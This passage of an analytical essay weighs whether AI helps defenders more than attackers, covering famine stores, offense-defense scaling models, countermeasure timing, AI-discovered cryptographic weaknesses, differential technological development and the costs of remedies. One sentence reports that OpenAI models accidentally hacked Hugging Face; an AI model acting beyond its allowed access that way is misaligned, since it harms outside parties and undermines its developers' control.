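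A rough calculation shows how preparation could help. Suppose the world has four months' supply of grain in store, a war halves harvests for two years, and animals normally eat a third of the grain. If nothing else changed, the world would be two months short of grain in the first year and six months short in the second. If people ate the animals' share, the world would need only eight months' supply a year. The harvest would provide six months' supply, and the stores would cover the other two in both years.

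The calculation assumes that food reaches everyone who needs it, which would be very hard with ports destroyed and governments hoarding food. AI could help plan deliveries and choose crops that tolerate cold. An industry large enough to multiply the world's warheads could also build many shelters and greenhouses. But governments would have to stock food and prepare the shelters before a war. These measures weaken another country's ability to retaliate much less than interceptors do, so they give it less reason to build more weapons.

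## Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

AI can help inspectors find secret plants and help governments prepare for an attack, but it can also help the people they are trying to stop. Many who expect AI to make the world safer think that defenders will gain more from it. Their argument comes to this:

1. Defenders have more money and computing power than attackers.
2. Defenders get the best AI models first.
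3. Those models find each serious threat, and a countermeasure to it, before attackers can use it.
4. Defenders put the countermeasure in place in time.

The argument is most convincing when the attacker is a small group, which can't outspend a government or an AI company. It is less convincing for conflicts between states, because each state buys both weapons and defences. If the country with the most computing power wants to disarm a rival, its lead in AI helps the attack.

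Some optimists also appeal to history. Tabarrok has argued that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes. The debate about his claim focused on a graph of death rates in conflicts, which show no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe objects in a reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, that deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons support his objection. They made it far easier to destroy a city than to protect one, yet nobody has died in a nuclear attack since 1945, because deterrence and restraint have kept governments from using them.

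*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears that the balance will be badly upset to the failed predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. Rising oil prices gave people a reason to save fuel and find alternatives, and a growing threat might similarly lead them to spend more on protection. But oil prices rose over years, and a new weapon might appear without such warning.

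### Whether more investment favours defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when both sides invest more, the advantage can move from attackers to defenders without any change in the kind of technology.

One of their models concerns software. A program has *N* flaws, and attackers want the ones that defenders have not found, because defenders fix the flaws they know about. Attackers put in effort *A* and defenders effort *D*, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws known only to attackers is

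min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so more searching helps attackers. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, attackers increasingly find ones that are already fixed. AI that makes everyone's searches more productive has the same effect as more searching, so it should help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders could benefit sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. Defenders would benefit later, or never, if programmers introduced flaws faster than defenders found them.

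Defenders also benefit from having more resources than attackers. If attackers make only a tenth of the defenders' effort, every figure in the table falls by nine-tenths. But even when defenders have fixed 99 of the 100 flaws, equally thorough attackers have a 99% chance of finding the last one. A bank may be able to tolerate that risk, but it would be unacceptable if a single successful attack could destroy civilisation.

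This pattern appears whenever four conditions hold. First, a defender who fully covers a point of attack is safe there. Second, defenders can cover every point if they invest enough. Third, if they invest less than that, they leave gaps that attackers can exploit. Fourth, an attack does real damage if it succeeds at even one point, and fails otherwise.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship firing interceptors at incoming missiles could ever surround itself with a complete wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. If each missile keeps the same small chance of getting through and both sides multiply their forces by ten, ten times as many missiles get through. Defending cities against nuclear missiles has the same problem.

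Undiscovered weapons don't meet the first condition. Defenders can remove a flaw they find in a program, but if physicists found a cheap way to cause mass destruction, they couldn't change the physics that made it possible, and some people would then know how to do it. Searching for such weapons therefore protects people only if it leads to a countermeasure or persuades others not to build them.

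### How long defenders keep the best models

AI companies can give defenders a head start by delaying wider access to new abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company planned to release the model widely but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

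Defenders' head start may be short. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter of 27 August in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. The companies sell security products and AI models, so they benefit if customers take the warning seriously. But they also know what their unreleased models can do, and admitting that their lead is short doesn't flatter them.

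Having a model first doesn't guarantee using it safely, either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July models from OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A developer's unreleased models are its most capable and least familiar, so an accident with one could happen before defenders have prepared.

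Early access also matters less against a government that can train leading models of its own.

### The timing condition

Even a long head start isn't enough if defenders need longer still. Let *h* be the time between the moment defenders could start work on a threat and the moment attackers could use it. Defenders need time *n* to notice the threat, *c* to devise a countermeasure and *d* to deploy it. They succeed only if

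*h* > *n* + *c* + *d*.

The head start *h* has three parts: how much later the attackers begin, how long they take to work out a method, and how long they take to build the weapon. On both sides, AI shortens the intellectual work more than it shortens construction, manufacturing and political agreement.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers start 6 months after defenders and need 60 months to work out a method and 12 to build the weapon, so they are ready 78 months after the defenders start. Defenders need 12 months to notice the threat, 24 to devise a countermeasure and 36 to deploy it, so they finish after 72 months, 6 months before the attackers. Now suppose AI makes the intellectual work ten times faster for both sides.

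| Case | Attackers ready after | Countermeasure in place after | Result for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78 months | 72 months | 6 months early |
| AI makes intellectual work ten times faster | 24 months | 40 months | 16 months late |
| The same, but deployment takes half as long | 24 months | 22 months | 2 months early |
| The same AI, but attackers start 24 months later instead of 6 | 42 months | 40 months | 2 months early |
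| The same AI, but the weapon takes five years to build | 72 months | 40 months | 32 months early |
| The same AI, but the weapon takes no time to build | 12 months | 40 months | 28 months late |

In the second row, AI speeds up intellectual work tenfold for both sides, but the defenders go from winning to losing because most of their remaining time is spent on deployment, which AI did not speed up. If AI made the intellectual work instant, the outcome would depend only on whether the defenders' deployment took less time than the attackers' delay and construction combined.

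This favours defenders against anyone who has to spend years building a nuclear industry, but it favours attackers if a recipe for ruin exists. The example also assumes that someone is looking for the threat. If defenders first learn of it from an attack, they have no head start.

Defenders can prepare before they know exactly what the threat is. Food stocks, shelters and guards around fissile material protect against several kinds of attack, and governments can start on them without a new discovery.

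### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and lets computers check who sent a message. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there.

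The companies promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This was a change from July, when Anthropic published two attacks openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication helped other researchers without putting anyone at risk.

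The case supports much of the optimistic argument. The defenders had the best models first, looked for weaknesses and found them. They also had a countermeasure ready, because the US standards agency, NIST, had already published "post-quantum" standards. These were designed to resist future quantum computers, and they rely on different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had argued in July that this was about the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones.

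Deployment is the slow part. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the target for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a presidential order of June 2026 gave American agencies much longer. They have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the whole move. If attackers found the same weaknesses in two years, many government systems would still be vulnerable, while the AI companies would be safe.

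It is not publicly known how long attackers will need. American agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others with similar models could find them too. The joint statement notes that American companies are not the only ones doing such research.

Some of the damage may also be irreversible. According to Matishak and Martin, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption. New software protects future messages, but not copies already collected. If a secret has to be kept for ten years and an adversary who already has a copy learns to break the old encryption in five, the secret is exposed even if its owner switched standards in the first year.

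### Why a city can't be patched

Software is unusually easy to defend because copying a correction takes almost no effort. One team can write it, and a billion computers can install it. A good correction also removes the flaw completely. But some computers can't accept corrections. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness now depends on being able to swap one algorithm for another, rather than on trusting any of them.

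Unlike a software patch, which can be copied to many computers, shelters against a nuclear explosion have to be built one by one, and those in Boston don't protect people in Chicago. Shelters also reduce deaths without preventing the attack. If a new discovery made nuclear weapons much easier to build, every large city would need protection at once.

Guarding fissile material is the defense most like a software patch, because it protects every city without changing any of them. Governments have to guard a limited number of plants and storage sites rather than everywhere people live, so in the terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, they may be able to cover every point of attack.

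Some threats, such as vacuum decay, would leave no time or means for a response, so people could only prevent the attempt. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technology people have. His example, which he thinks is implausible, is a cheap and easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. AI could help against such a threat only by warning people in time and in a way that made them stop.

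### Differential technological development

If safety depends on the order of discoveries, people might try to change that order. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 and called it differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Even if people eventually build every possible technology, they are safer if the countermeasure comes before the weapon. Bostrom later cited better detection of secret weapons programmes as an example of what to speed up.

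In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea he calls d/acc, for "defensive acceleration". He wants technologists to concentrate on tools that make people safer without giving a central authority more power over them. Bostrom, by contrast, had listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. Buterin's approach suits software, which people can secure themselves. It is harder to apply to nuclear weapons, because the most effective countermeasure is for governments and inspectors to keep control of fissile material.

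Both proposals require people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, shows how difficult that can be. A missile shield looks defensive, but it can make a first strike more tempting. Submarines that guarantee retaliation carry weapons of mass destruction, but their purpose may be to deter anyone from using such weapons. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it from the victims. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often say the answer in a given case is obvious but disagree about what it is.

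They also disagree about superintelligence. In 2002 Bostrom thought it was worth promoting because it would shorten the dangerous period between a new weapon and an adequate defence. Nielsen objects that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more. The timing example shows how matters could get worse even if AI helped both equally. Nielsen has nevertheless come to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop defences will be essential. He advises having independent people with different backgrounds repeatedly reassess whether a line of work is protective.

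### Who pays for safety

Knowing which technologies protect people doesn't ensure that anyone will pay for them. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers quickly and visibly suffer without it. For example, the de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner. After three of them crashed within a year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft.

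Markets are much worse at dealing with harm that is slow, hard to see or spread over many people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed their owners, so manufacturers replaced it with chemicals called CFCs. The change protected customers but damaged the ozone layer. It took decades to understand that damage and an international treaty to address it.

A customer can buy a safer aircraft but can't buy a private share of protection against nuclear-scale weapons. If one country secures its fissile material, people everywhere benefit, including those who paid nothing. A company that prevents an attack may also never be able to show that there would have been one. The cryptography case was easier because Anthropic and OpenAI had their own systems to protect. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies,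 including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch.

Governments can pay for what markets neglect, as they already do for weapons inspectors. Nielsen also suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products do to others, perhaps through an "AI danger tax". A tax would work best for harms that happen often enough to measure. Nobody could calculate the right tax for a catastrophe that may never happen, and no company could pay for the damage if it did. Nielsen notes that Bostrom and Buterin leave the basic problem unsolved, and his own suggestions don't fully solve it either.

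### Countermeasures that reveal the threat

Researchers usually have to understand a weapon before they can defend against it, and what they learn can help an attacker. Keeping the details secret doesn't remove this danger, because anyone who learns that a weapon is possible knows that it's worth trying to find out how to build it. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had this advantage over the scientists at Los Alamos, since they already knew that an atomic bomb would work.

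Nielsen thinks describing a danger can lead people to pursue it, and compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's name summons it. After McPhee's book reported Ted Taylor's worries about crude bombs, at least two people worked out designs of their own. Nielsen also thinks early warnings about AI inspired several ambitious people to found what became the leading AI companies. Curiosity adds to the danger, and he admits that, as a scientist, he is strongly tempted to prove that such weapons are possible. He argues that scientists should resist this temptation.

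But staying silent about a threat is also risky, because defenders can't prepare for it and other researchers may stumble into it. Nielsen gives the example of scientists who were working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. When a group of scientists concluded that such bacteria might escape immune defences and cause mass extinctions, many who had worked on the idea published a warning and publicly gave up the work. They could hardly have persuaded others to stop without explaining the danger.

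The right choice depends on who needs to know. If a few companies or government offices can fix the problem, researchers can tell them privately. If thousands of organisations have to act, the warning must be public, though it can leave out the method. This is roughly what happened with cryptography. The first official warnings, on 2 December, didn't identify the discoveries, and they caused confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

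That advice worked because businesses could follow it without knowing what was wrong with the old systems. This might not work for a new weapon. If governments suddenly restricted a common material, people would ask why, and some would work out the answer, as Bostrom's imaginary Szilard discovered.

### What the remedies would cost

| Remedy | Whom it could stop | Main weakness | Cost to liberty | Cost to science |
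|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to the best models | People who depend on other people's AI | Other developers catch up | Companies and governments decide who gets powerful tools | Honest researchers wait or lose some uses |
| Control of materials | Anyone who needs something scarce | Fails if the ingredients are common | Low for most people | Low outside a few fields |
| Much stronger policing | Individuals and small groups, whatever their weapon | Doesn't restrain the government in charge | Very high | High if officials watch all research |
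| Slower AI development | Everyone who depends on new AI discoveries | Rivals may not slow down | Moderate, and higher as computing gets cheaper | High, including for medicine and defence |

Controlling materials is the least burdensome of these remedies because few people have any use for fissile material. Bostrom originally thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult for technologies that don't need rare materials or large plants, but nuclear weapons need both, so his doubts don't apply to them.

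Limits on access to models lengthen the defenders' head start. In the timing example, keeping attackers away from a capable model for another 18 months was enough to save the defenders. The downside grows with the length of the delay and the number of people kept out, and somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. A university in a poor country might wait years for a tool that a large American company gets at once.

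Much stronger policing is the only remedy in the table that could work against a cheap weapon made from common materials once people know how to build it. To illustrate what this might take, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious activity and alerts officers. He recognises that a tyrant could use such a system. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, although he has sketched the idea of surveillance that could be proved beneficial. A government with this much power could suppress its critics permanently, and people would have to accept that danger before anyone had shown that such a weapon exists.

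Slowing AI development gives defenders time, but only for countermeasures they can already work on. They could use an extra two years to secure fissile material, replace old cryptography or stock food, but the delay would do little against a weapon that remains unknown until AI invents it. If only the most careful developers slowed down, they would lose some of their lead over the others.

Even an imperfect slowdown can help. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having although they won't stop a determined burglar. His example of a barrier that has held for years is the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced computer chips. Under American pressure, it has restricted sales to China since 2018, and Nielsen thinks others might need well over a decade to match its machines. Governments could use such a bottleneck to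 slow AI without watching everybody who owns a computer, but only until someone else learns to build the machines or developers learn to make do with older chips.
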